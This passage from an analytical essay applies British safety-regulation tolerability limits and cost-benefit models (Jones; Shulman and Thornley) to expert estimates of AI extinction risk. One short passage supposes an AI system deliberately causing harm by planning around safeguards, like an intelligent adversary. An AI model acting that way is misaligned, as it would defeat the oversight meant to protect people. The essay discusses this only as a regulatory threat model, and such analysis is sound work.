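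The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used those numbers to argue that cost-benefit analysis should give extra weight to catastrophic losses. He thought a government that could eliminate either risk for the same cost should start with the one that might kill 200 million people, about two thirds of the US population at the time. In his view, losing that many people would do much more than a million times the social harm of losing 200.

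Most of the public seems not to share this view. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. Thirteen showed a preference for the more catastrophic option, three showed catastrophe aversion and three were mixed. In one set of experiments from 1983, with possible tolls between 100 and 100,000, at least 70% of participants preferred a risk of more deaths to the certainty of fewer.

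The wording of a question can reverse people's preferences about risks to life. In a well-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked participants to choose between two programmes for a disease expected to kill 600 people. Under one, 400 would certainly die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. When the outcomes were described as deaths, 78% chose the gamble, but when the same outcomes were described as lives saved, 72% chose the certain result. A regulator who wanted to base a weighting on such preferences would first have to decide which wording's answers to use.

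Transport surveys are closer to the way the British government values safety. Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, found that safety on the London Underground deserved a substantially higher value than road safety. The difference apparently came from control, voluntariness and responsibility, and owed "nothing whatsoever" to the possibility of large accidents. Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010), in *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety*, likewise found that people did not value preventing a death significantly more when it would occur in an accident with several victims. People did place more value on preventing deaths caused by a railway failure than deaths caused by an adult victim's own irresponsible behaviour.

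These findings support HSE's decision to prefer expected deaths to an explicit weighting for large accidents, although its screening tools for chemical sites still calculated a weighted index. The surveys suggest a different reason to spend more on preventing extinction by AI, since almost all the victims would have had no control over the technology. That reason would apply equally to a single bystander, so it supports a higher value per death rather than a factor that grows with the death toll.

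The surveys are weak evidence about extinction. Participants made hypothetical choices from the unfamiliar position of a social planner, and most of the questions involved fewer than 1,000 people. Sunstein's questions went up to 200 million deaths, and his participants also tended to give the catastrophic risk low priority. He suspected that people neglect improbable but enormous harms. If he is right, their answers reflect a mistake that regulators should correct, but the argument for extra weight then has to come from ethics rather than from the surveys.

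Rheinberger and Treich give two examples of why it can matter whether people die together. The US President and Vice President do not travel on the same plane, so that one crash cannot kill both. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly on some of four aircraft, one of which is defective. Each person's chance of survival is the same whether they fly together or split up, but if they fly together there is almost no chance that some will be left to mourn the others. Schelling thought society should encourage them to take the same plane.

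Extinction would leave nobody to mourn, so Schelling's reason would count in its favour when compared with the same number of expected deaths spread over many accidents. The President's travel arrangements are a better comparison. Losing both leaders is so bad because neither is left to carry on, and extinction would leave nobody at all to carry on. But this is a reason to treat the death of the last survivors differently, which a factor based on the number of deaths cannot do. If a catastrophe with a one in a million annual probability killed 99% of people and left 80 million alive, Goose's formula would give a factor of 91, the same as for extinction.

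## AI extinction estimates on the tolerability scale

A disproportion factor is useful only where regulators weigh a risk against the cost of reducing it. They do not do this in the intolerable region, so the factor is useful for AI extinction only if that risk falls outside the region. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) gives numbers for the region's boundary, and surveys of AI researchers give probabilities to compare with them.

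### The British limits

The limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for a worker, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society". HSE treats a risk below about one in a million a year as broadly acceptable for either group.

Few activities come near the upper limits. In the late 1990s, gas accidents killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Great Britain each year. HSE still took enforcement action against landlords who avoided safety checks, because public concern about them outweighed the low average risk.

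HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk of an accident that could kill 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable when the estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. This limit comes from a study of the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risks Parliament discussed and ministers judged to be just tolerable after improvements. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) has a stricter limit for nuclear sites, 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill 100 or more people.

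HSE describes its criteria as guidelines to be applied with common sense, and warns that the criterion for 50 deaths may not be valid even for a burst dam.

### What AI researchers estimate

AI Impacts, a research organisation, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). One question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with no deadline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers. The median was also 5% for a version limited to the next 100 years, according to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, which mistakenly calls it a mean.

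AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. On the question without a deadline, the median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

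The other 49% gave less than 10%, and some forecasters give much lower estimates. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reports the results of a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. The tournament's superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave a median of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI before 2100. Its AI experts gave a median of 3%.

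Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The rest don't necessarily think it improbable, since a researcher could give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation.

At the other extreme, some prominent researchers give a high probability for the near future. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance above 10% over the same period, according to Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí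 bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. Palisade admits that its sample is unrepresentative because it found people through its own contacts.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilisation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes this estimate among warnings about extinction, but people might survive such a catastrophe.

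### Comparing the estimates with the limits

HSE's limits are annual, so each estimate has to be spread over a number of years. A 5% chance of extinction within 100 years is about 5 in 10,000 a year for each person, or five times the public limit. That is half the limit for workers, but very few of the people at risk work in AI.

The other figures in the table come from the same conversion, not directly from HSE or the forecasters. For the 2024 survey, the conversion assumes a 100-year period because the question had no deadline.

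| Estimate | Period | Annual chance of death | Multiple of the public limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022: 0.38% | 78 years | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 |
| AI experts, 2022: 3% | 78 years | 1 in 2,600 | 4 |
| AI researchers, 2023: 5% | 100 years | 1 in 2,000 | 5 |
| AI researchers, 2024: 10% | 100 years | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Hinton, 2026: 10% | 10 years | 1 in 100 | 100 |

The public limit corresponds to a chance of about 1% over a century, and a risk is broadly acceptable below about 1 in 10,000 over the same period. The middle band lies between these limits, and there the dutyholder weighs cost against benefit. The superforecasters' median estimate for AI falls in this band, at about 50 times the broadly acceptable threshold.

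The conversion could overstate or understate the annual risk. AI Impacts asked about disempowerment as well as extinction, and people could lose control of their future without anyone dying, so the chance of death may be well below 5%. But the risk is unlikely to be the same every year. If the whole 5% fell in the ten years after the first systems capable of causing extinction appeared, the annual risk in that decade would be about 50 times the public limit.

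HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people is a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year, or 0.01 expected deaths a year. In its withdrawn guidance for chemical sites, HSE kept expected deaths constant by assuming that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion as the death toll rises. Extended to 8 billion deaths, this rule would give a far stricter limit of about 1.25 in a trillion a year, though HSE did not apply it to anything like extinction.

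| Deaths in one event | HSE's criterion | ONR's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year | – |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 8 trillion |

Only the first number in each column is official, and the rest are extensions of it. A 5% chance over a century is about 400 million times the extended HSE limit. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 40 million times the limit, so the risk fails this criterion whether they or the AI researchers are right.

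The extended limit deserves much less confidence than the individual one. HSE wrote the criterion for a single industrial activity, such as one company's chemical site, while AI is a worldwide industry that could benefit people everywhere. Large activities can cause many more expected deaths and still be tolerable. Traffic killed more than 5,000 people a year in Britain when HSE revised its tolerability document in 1992. That is 500,000 times the 0.01 expected deaths in HSE's criterion, although those deaths happened in separate crashes.

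If a regulator let the whole AI industry cause a million times as many expected deaths as a chemical site, the limit for extinction would rise to 1.25 in a million a year. The 5% estimate would still be about 400 times that limit, and the superforecasters' estimate about 40 times.

The strict version would also be impossible to check, because no test could show that an AI system's annual chance of causing extinction was below one in a trillion. Enforcing that limit would in effect ban the technology.

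A risk can also be placed in the intolerable region without any estimate of its probability. HSE believes that society finds some risks unacceptable because their consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood". In HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), one reason to refuse a risk altogether is that its outcome is "so unacceptable". Extinction fits that description if any outcome does. This is a good reply to someone who would put AI in a lower band only because they consider extinction improbable.

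HSE's examples of banned activities include making or using 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that is very hard to contain, and using certain lead glazes in pottery. HSE keeps these bans partly because safer alternatives exist and controlling the risk would take disproportionate effort. These substances have known victims, so the bans are weak precedents for banning something because of a remote but extreme outcome.

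### What the intolerable label does

HSE rules out an activity with an intolerable risk unless it can be modified to reduce the risk or there are "exceptional reasons" to keep it. In its withdrawn guidance for chemical sites, HSE put the disproportion factor for such risks at "very high, or infinite" and said in the same sentence that the balancing test does not apply to them.

This passage is therefore poor evidence that British regulators have ever used an infinite factor. HSE was describing what the factor would have to be if the rule were expressed as a ratio. It also expected operators to reduce these risks "almost regardless of cost", which is slightly weaker than requiring reduction at any cost.

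The passage covers only risks to individuals. HSE used softer language for accidents that could kill many people at once, calling the top region of risk "uncomfortably high". Its policy was not to force companies to reduce risks that were unacceptable only because of how many people might die. In the short term, it asked companies to adopt low-cost or reasonable-cost measures voluntarily. Under that policy, HSE could not have used the limit of 1.25 in a trillion to close anything.

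ONR is more cautious about the size of the factor. Where a nuclear site exceeds a limit that is not set by law, ONR says the disproportion should be "very high", without mentioning infinity. It describes tolerability as its own policy for deciding where to focus and how to respond. No law requires a risk to be tolerable, apart from a few legally binding limits on radiation doses.

This separation could matter for AI. ONR can consider shutting down or restricting a nuclear facility whose risk is above the limit, even if the operator has met its legal duty. An AI developer in the same position could not use its past spending on safety as a defence.

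Stopping an activity does not require unlimited spending. The operator loses its profits from the activity, which are finite, and no longer has to buy safeguards that only made sense while the activity was running. Calling a risk intolerable means that the activity's benefits do not justify it. It does not mean that the operator or society should spend any finite sum, however large, to reduce the risk slightly.

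### The exception

ONR's rule on shutting down has an exception for cases with no safer alternative. An old nuclear waste store fits this exception because closing it would not remove the waste, and emptying it may temporarily increase the risk. ONR lets such a facility continue only if the operator shows that it has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk further in the short term. ONR also wants a clear plan to reduce the risk as soon as is reasonably practicable.

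AI developers could argue that they are in a similar position, because if one careful company stopped, less careful rivals would carry on. ONR's policy gives this some support, since it allows ONR, when deciding how to act, to consider whether delaying work at one site would increase the risk at another. HSE also accepts that what is tolerable may differ "in peace or war", which could help a developer that presented its work as part of a contest between countries.

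The comparison with nuclear waste is weak for an AI system that does not exist yet. The waste is dangerous whether or not the operator acts, but a developer can avoid creating a more dangerous system by not training it. A model that anyone can already download is more like the waste. Irving also rejects the argument about rivals. According to SMARTmania, he thinks companies exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination, and that they could stop unilaterally. If he is right, there is a safer alternative and the exception does not apply.

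### Opinion in place of accident records

Nobody can count human extinctions the way HSE could count deaths from gas, and the people who study AI have no tested method for estimating the chance of one. Hinton acknowledged this in the interview where he gave his 10% estimate, saying "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is framed. In the 2024 survey, researchers' median date for a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans was 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises AI Impacts' framing of the extinction question. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the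 survey's leader replies that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is.

The answers also depend on who responds. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience's median estimate was about 50%, on a question adapted from one where AI researchers' median was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the gap to self-selection, as well as to changes in the wording and the two years between the surveys. AI Impacts' sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it used. It is hard to know whether including more of them would raise or lower the median.

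A regulator can still use these estimates. HSE wants assessments to use the best available scientific advice when evidence is lacking, and says that uncertainty may require more attention to consequences than to likelihood. The estimates show that many researchers do not consider the risk negligible, but they are not good enough to establish whether it is just above or just below the public limit.

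A deeper problem is that an AI system might cause harm deliberately. ONR does not use its numerical framework for nuclear security because the threat comes from an "intelligent adversary" whose planned actions, unlike many safety risks, are not suited to numerical estimation. Instead, it judges the threat and the vulnerability of likely targets qualitatively. If the danger is that an AI system will plan around the safeguards, ONR's approach to sabotage may be a better model than its approach to reactor accidents.

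### Dividing the risk among developers

AI Impacts asked about the total risk from all future AI, while a regulator has to deal with particular companies. Suppose 20 developers contributed equally to a total risk of 5 in 10,000 a year, which is five times the public limit. Each would add 1 in 40,000, a quarter of the limit, so all of them would pass. If the risk came equally from 500 AI systems, each would add 1 in a million, about the level HSE regards as broadly acceptable, but everyone would still face the same total risk.

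British practice prevents a company from dividing up its own risk in this way. ONR's limit for a member of the public covers all accidents at a site, and ONR expects the operator to consider the site as a whole. But a dutyholder is not responsible for the risks other companies create. This is usually harmless for nuclear sites because most people do not live next to several reactors, but everyone is exposed to the risk from every AI developer.

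A regulator could avoid the problem by setting one limit for the whole industry and dividing it among developers. If the public limit of 1 in 10,000 a year covered all AI, each of the 20 developers would be allowed 1 in 200,000. These shares would be hard to justify, because the developers would not be equally dangerous and a new one would reduce everyone else's allowance.

Dividing the total risk among developers does little to bring it within the extended limit for large accidents. At the 5% estimate, there would have to be 400 million equally dangerous developers for each one's share to fall within that limit.

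### Limits for frontier AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the 2024 paper that suggested using ALARP, discusses limits that AI companies could set for themselves on how much risk is acceptable. Its example is a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. The paper leaves both numbers blank, so the example can't be compared with HSE's figures.

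The form solves one problem by measuring how much risk a particular system adds, but it does not stop these additions from accumulating. If an increase of 0.01 percentage points applied to everyone's annual chance of death, a single system would use up HSE's entire public limit.

The paper advises companies to set risk thresholds but, for now, to base most decisions on capability thresholds, because risk estimates are too unreliable. A capability threshold is an ability that would make an AI system too dangerous without stronger safeguards, such as helping someone with little training to make a biological weapon. Developers' safety frameworks mostly use capability thresholds too. Testers can check a capability much more easily than they can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. But these frameworks give no annual probability of death, so a regulator cannot tell which of HSE's bands a system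 belongs in, or whether the remaining risk is tolerable with the safeguards in place.

Expert estimates suggest that a limit like HSE's would be hard to meet. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks from AI. The experts gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continued as usual. With pragmatic safeguards, five were still above 10%, including dangerous capabilities and attacks with weapons or cyber tools. The survey's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

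A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year. HSE's criterion, extended to a million deaths, would set a limit of 1 in 100 million a year, about two million times lower. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because $100 billion in losses would also have counted as a catastrophe, and some of the risks, such as unemployment, might never kill a million people. But if only one in a thousand of these catastrophes involved a million deaths, the risk would still be about 2,000 times the extended limit.

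*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* considers regulators the most legitimate bodies to set such limits. HSE, itself a regulator, wrote that the final judgement on whether a risk is tolerable belongs to the people who have to bear it. The British Parliament could discuss the Canvey Island risk on behalf of the people who lived nearby, but no parliament represents everyone who would die in an extinction. AI researchers also disagree about how fast to proceed. Portfolio reports that 34% of respondents to the 2024 survey would be most optimistic if AI progress were faster over the next five years, and 34% if it were slower.

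## Jones's model of what people alive today would pay

People can judge a risk they bear by how much of their income they would give up to reduce it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) calculates this amount for extinction by AI. In his main version, people care only about their own lives, not future generations, and he applies no disproportion factor. The result is what people would choose to spend on their own safety without a legal requirement to spend more.

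### How the model works

Jones uses one representative person to stand for the whole population. This person divides an income, y, between consumption, c, and measures that reduce the risk from AI, x. After about ten years comes a single moment of danger. Everyone dies with probability δ(x), and if they survive, the risk never returns. The person chooses x to make this total as large as possible:

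u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c = y − x.

Here u(c) is the utility, or wellbeing, a person gets from consuming c during the first ten years. V is the utility of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it by 1% a year because it comes later. Spending more on safety raises the chance of enjoying V but leaves less to consume during those ten years.

At the best level of spending, one more dollar would do as much harm as good:

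u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V.

The left side is the utility lost by consuming a dollar less. The right side is how much spending that dollar lowers the probability of extinction, multiplied by the discounted value of surviving. If the left side is larger even when nobody has spent anything, the best amount to spend is zero.

Jones rearranges this condition into a form that is easier to check:

safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

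Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life is worth about 180 years of consumption. With a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of 0.01, which Jones considers a plausible minimum, the product of the three numbers is 0.018, which already supports spending about 1.8% of gross domestic product (GDP).

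A full solution needs a formula for how the risk responds to money:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−ax).

The risk is δ₀ if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove at most a share φ of that risk, and the parameter a sets how quickly it does so. Each additional dollar removes less risk than the one before. It is also a greater sacrifice, because Jones assumes that halving a person's consumption makes a dollar four times as valuable to them.

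### Results

In the main version, the risk is 1% and half of it is removable. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also varies the assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Main version | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
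| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates four fifths of it | 12.5% |
| Value of a statistical life of $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |

More effective safety measures can lower the best budget, as the sixth row shows, because less money then does most of the work.

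Since nobody knows the right assumptions, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges, such as 0 to 2% for the initial risk. The budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations, zero in about 33%, and a token amount in between in fewer than 2%. When Jones let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

The cases where the best amount to spend is zero combine low risk with ineffective spending. Jones shows that spending nothing becomes best if money is only a fifth as effective as in the main version and the other approximations hold. The same happens if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

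The disagreement between forecasters in the previous section therefore makes a large difference to the best budget. The AI researchers' median of 5% over a century is about 0.5% a decade, for which the best budget is 8.3% of GDP. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 is about 0.05% a decade, for which the best budget is zero on Jones's other assumptions. If the whole 0.38% risk fell in the next ten years, the best budget would be about 5% of GDP.

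The effectiveness of spending is the weakest part of the model. Nobody has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars removes, so Jones's wide range of values reflects that uncertainty rather than an estimate. The average of 8.1% would fall if he gave more weight to the possibility that spending does little to reduce the risk. A newspaper column in DT Next called the probabilities he collected "estimates, or guesstimates". Jones wrote that the question had at first seemed too open-ended for standard economics.

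In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that he could not give the exact number but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. This more modest claim is easier to defend than the 15.8% figure, though it still does not hold in a third of his simulations.

In an earlier paper, Jones asked whether the growth from advanced AI would be worth the risk. In the new model, he also assumes that someone will develop such AI whatever happens. The model's only safeguard is spending, so a regulator can't use it to judge whether delaying a system would be cheaper.

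### The Covid comparison

Jones took the idea from the pandemic. Covid had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people limited their economic activity to avoid it. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. Jones argues that if giving up 4% of GDP was reasonable for Covid, a similar amount could be reasonable for AI.

Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was fairly short, whereas his model calls for spending over a decade, and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. In an earlier paper, he, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow found that people would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid Covid altogether, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%.

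The 4% may be weak evidence of how much people value their lives. GDP per person in the United States is about $85,000, so 4% is $3,400. If that sacrifice had removed a 0.3% chance of death for everyone, people would have paid only about $1.1 million per death avoided, a ninth of the value Jones uses, though they might have been willing to pay more. Covid was also killing people they knew, and staying at home had an obvious connection to staying alive. Spending on AI safety would have to begin without such deaths or such an obvious connection to survival, so the comparison is better evidence that a society can bear such a cost than that it would agree to bear it.

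### Why the value of a statistical life does not scale up

If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. This is more than a year's average income in the United States, but it is not absurd, because the payment protects several decades of remaining life. Jones notes that someone could spread it over 10 or 20 years, at about 5–10% of income a year.

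A disproportion factor of ten raises the limit to $1 million per person. The country produces only about $850,000 per person over ten years, so no cost it could pay would be grossly disproportionate.

The problem comes from using a price for small risks to value a large one. Someone who pays $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death gives up a holiday or some savings. Avoiding a 1% chance at the same rate would cost $100,000, and some of that would come out of food and rent. The average American would consume about $2.2 million over another 40 years at today's rate. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 22% risk would cost all of that, and with a disproportion factor of ten, so would avoiding a 2.2% risk.

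What people own therefore limits how much they can pay to remove a risk, but not how much compensation they might demand to accept a risk that someone else wants to impose.

Jones's model keeps spending within the ceiling because the person can't spend more than their income. It also shows what a disproportion factor does near the ceiling. The table multiplies the benefit side of his condition by various factors and keeps the main version's assumptions. Only the first row is his own result.

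| Disproportion factor | Spending, share of GDP each year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.53% |
| 100 | 60% | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 0.50% |
| 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 0.50% |

Raising the factor from one to ten costs another 24% of GDP a year and lowers the risk by about 0.13 percentage points. Raising it from ten to a hundred costs a further 21% and lowers the risk by about 0.02 points. No finite factor would justify spending all income, because the model assumes a dollar becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero, though real people would starve well before consumption got that low.

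The disproportion factor can still matter for extinction when the initial risk is small, though a large factor becomes meaningless when the risk is already large. The factor and the initial risk are multiplied together in Jones's condition, so a 0.05% risk with a factor of ten justifies the same spending as a 0.5% risk with a factor of one. Someone who accepted the superforecasters' estimate would spend nothing under an ordinary cost-benefit test and 8.3% of GDP under the stricter British one.

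Whether a disproportion factor is fair also depends on who pays. When a chemical company has to spend ten times the benefit of a safeguard, its owners pay to protect its neighbours. When the whole population is both at risk and paying, a factor of ten makes people spend up to ten times what their own safety is worth to them. An AI developer's shareholders are a small part of the population, so a factor above one could still make sense while the developer is paying. It makes much less sense once the cost is a noticeable share of GDP, because the public is then paying through higher taxes or lost income.

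### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley arrive at large sums without a model of utility. They use the method US agencies already apply to roads and pollution, and argue that by this method governments should spend far more to prevent catastrophes than they do now, even if future generations don't matter.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these give a risk of at least 17%, or about 1.85% a decade. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so such a catastrophe would kill more than half of them. An average American's chance of dying in one in the next ten years is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times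 the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley then propose a set of measures that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over the decade. They expect these to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation has four steps:

- Lowering the risk by 0.1 points lowers each American's chance of death by at least 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
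- At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, they are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, this becomes $646 billion.

The benefit is about 1.6 times the cost. About 80% of it, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive today, so the benefit exceeds the cost even without counting children born during the decade. Shulman and Thornley consider these inputs too cautious. Their best estimate of the risk reduction is 0.5 points, and with the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit would be more than 20 times the cost.

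The reduction in risk is so small that its value stays below the budget ceiling. Even before discounting, it is worth $3,850 to each American, less than 5% of a year's GDP per person. A disproportion factor of ten would raise that to $38,500, which people could still pay over a decade. Multiplying up the value of a statistical life is reasonable for a measure of this size, though not for removing the whole 1% risk.

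The evidence for a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is weak. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a very large number of worlds like ours and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this "a low bar", and it may well be, but nobody can test the claim. The result depends directly on this figure, and the measures would fail on the cautious inputs if the reduction were 0.05 points.

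Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics rather than to AI, including a system that monitors waste water for new pathogens and costs more than $10 billion a year to run. Research on AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion over the whole decade. With the cautious inputs, this research would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. This supports spending billions on AI safety, far less than the hundreds of billions a year in Jones's paper.

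Ord, whose estimates they used, raised several objections in an online discussion, *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*. One was that the package's average benefit proves little, because a government can fund the best measures and drop the rest. If the whole package only just passes, the weaker parts probably fail. Thornley agreed that this was important but thought each measure would plausibly pass on more realistic inputs. The objection is especially strong under the ALARP test, which requires an operator to consider safeguards one by one and doesn't let them use a very good one to justify a poor one.

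Another objection was that the argument works badly outside the United States. Britain has about a fifth of the American population and, by Ord's estimate, values a life at about a fifth as much, so he thought the package would fail there by a factor of about 25. But 25 is how many times smaller the benefit would be than in the United States. Since the American benefit is 1.6 times the cost, the package would fail in Britain by a factor of about 15. On Shulman and Thornley's less cautious inputs, it would fall only slightly short there, with a benefit of about 0.8 times the cost.

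A disproportion factor of ten would easily reverse that last result. British law does not apply the factor to a government choosing what to fund, but the example shows that the factor can matter more than the sum when only one country pays. Each country counts only its own citizens, so all of them spend too little. Thornley answered that countries could share the cost. Ord replied that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach and that relying on them weakens the case.

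Ord also pointed out that officials dislike making large funding decisions on speculative numbers. Thornley agreed that this was a major problem, but said that an unbiased speculative estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. It is hard to check that an estimate is unbiased when it comes from people who already want more spending.

### Adding future generations

Jones adds future people by increasing V, the value of surviving. He counts only as many future people as there are people alive today, and values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old because they would live it in full. The best budget in the main version rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. In the simulations, the average best budget rises from 8.1% to 18.4%, and the share of simulations in which the best budget is zero falls from 33% to 15%.

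A much larger future has less effect than one might expect. Raising the value of surviving has the same effect in Jones's condition as applying a disproportion factor, so the earlier table covers this case too. If future people made survival a thousand times as valuable, the present generation would spend 77% of its income, but the first 60% of income would already remove almost all the removable risk.

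How much future people count depends heavily on the discount rate. Saving a life valued at $7 million a century from now is worth about $8,000 today at a discount rate of 7% a year, about $364,000 at 3%, and about $2.6 million at 1%. If 130 million people were born every year forever, all of them together would count as much as 1.9 billion people alive now at 7%, 4.3 billion at 3%, and 13 billion at 1%. Ordinary discount rates therefore add between about a quarter and one and a half times the present population of 8 billion, and the total grows without limit only if the rate is zero.

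ONR is suspicious of discounting when it works against safety. At a 3% discount rate, dismantling an old reactor for £1 billion in 50 years costs only £228 million in today's money, so an operator could argue for waiting. ONR typically rejects arguments for delay that rest on discounted future costs alone. It also expects dutyholders to protect future generations as effectively as the present one, which, applied literally, would mean a discount rate of zero for lives.

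But ONR's expectation concerns people who will exist and could suffer from today's waste. Extinction would prevent future people from existing, and whether that harms them or is bad in some other way is a separate question. Someone can accept that a child born in 2150 deserves as much protection from radiation as a child today, and still deny that anyone owes it to that child to make sure they are born. ONR's guidance therefore doesn't show that British law already counts the loss of all later generations.

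Shulman and Thornley think governments should not base policy on the moral loss of future generations never existing. A government that treated this loss as overwhelming, they argue, would have to impose extreme costs on people today for tiny reductions in risk. It might build permanent underground colonies, pay scientists large salaries to stay out of risky fields, and cut pensions and medical care to fund this. They call such a policy "democratically unacceptable". They also think it would reduce risk little more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis would, because the best measures already pass a cost-benefit test and each new measure leaves less risk for the next one to remove.

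Jones's model only partly supports them on this last point. In the main version, people acting out of ordinary self-interest eliminate about two thirds of the removable risk. The remaining third is a sixth of a percentage point, and eliminating it could be worth a great deal to someone who cares about all future generations.

Ord objected to the phrase "democratically unacceptable" in the same discussion. He wrote that voters elect politicians partly to show moral leadership, and cited the ending of slavery. He thought the real limit was what a government could get away with politically. He also called it a straw man to suppose that anyone wants to force wildly unpopular policies on voters. Thornley replied that he and Shulman had no particular opponent in mind. He did not object to campaigning for future people, but he thought a government would act wrongly, not just unwisely, if it went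 far beyond what the present generation was willing to pay for them.

Shulman and Thornley would bring future generations into the calculation through what people alive today are willing to pay for their benefit. If Americans would each contribute $5 a year to improve humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a few people might survive a catastrophe. The sum is finite and affordable because it is limited to what people are willing to pay, but it depends on what they have been thinking about. In a survey the paper cites, 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when people were told to suppose that future life would be much better than today's.

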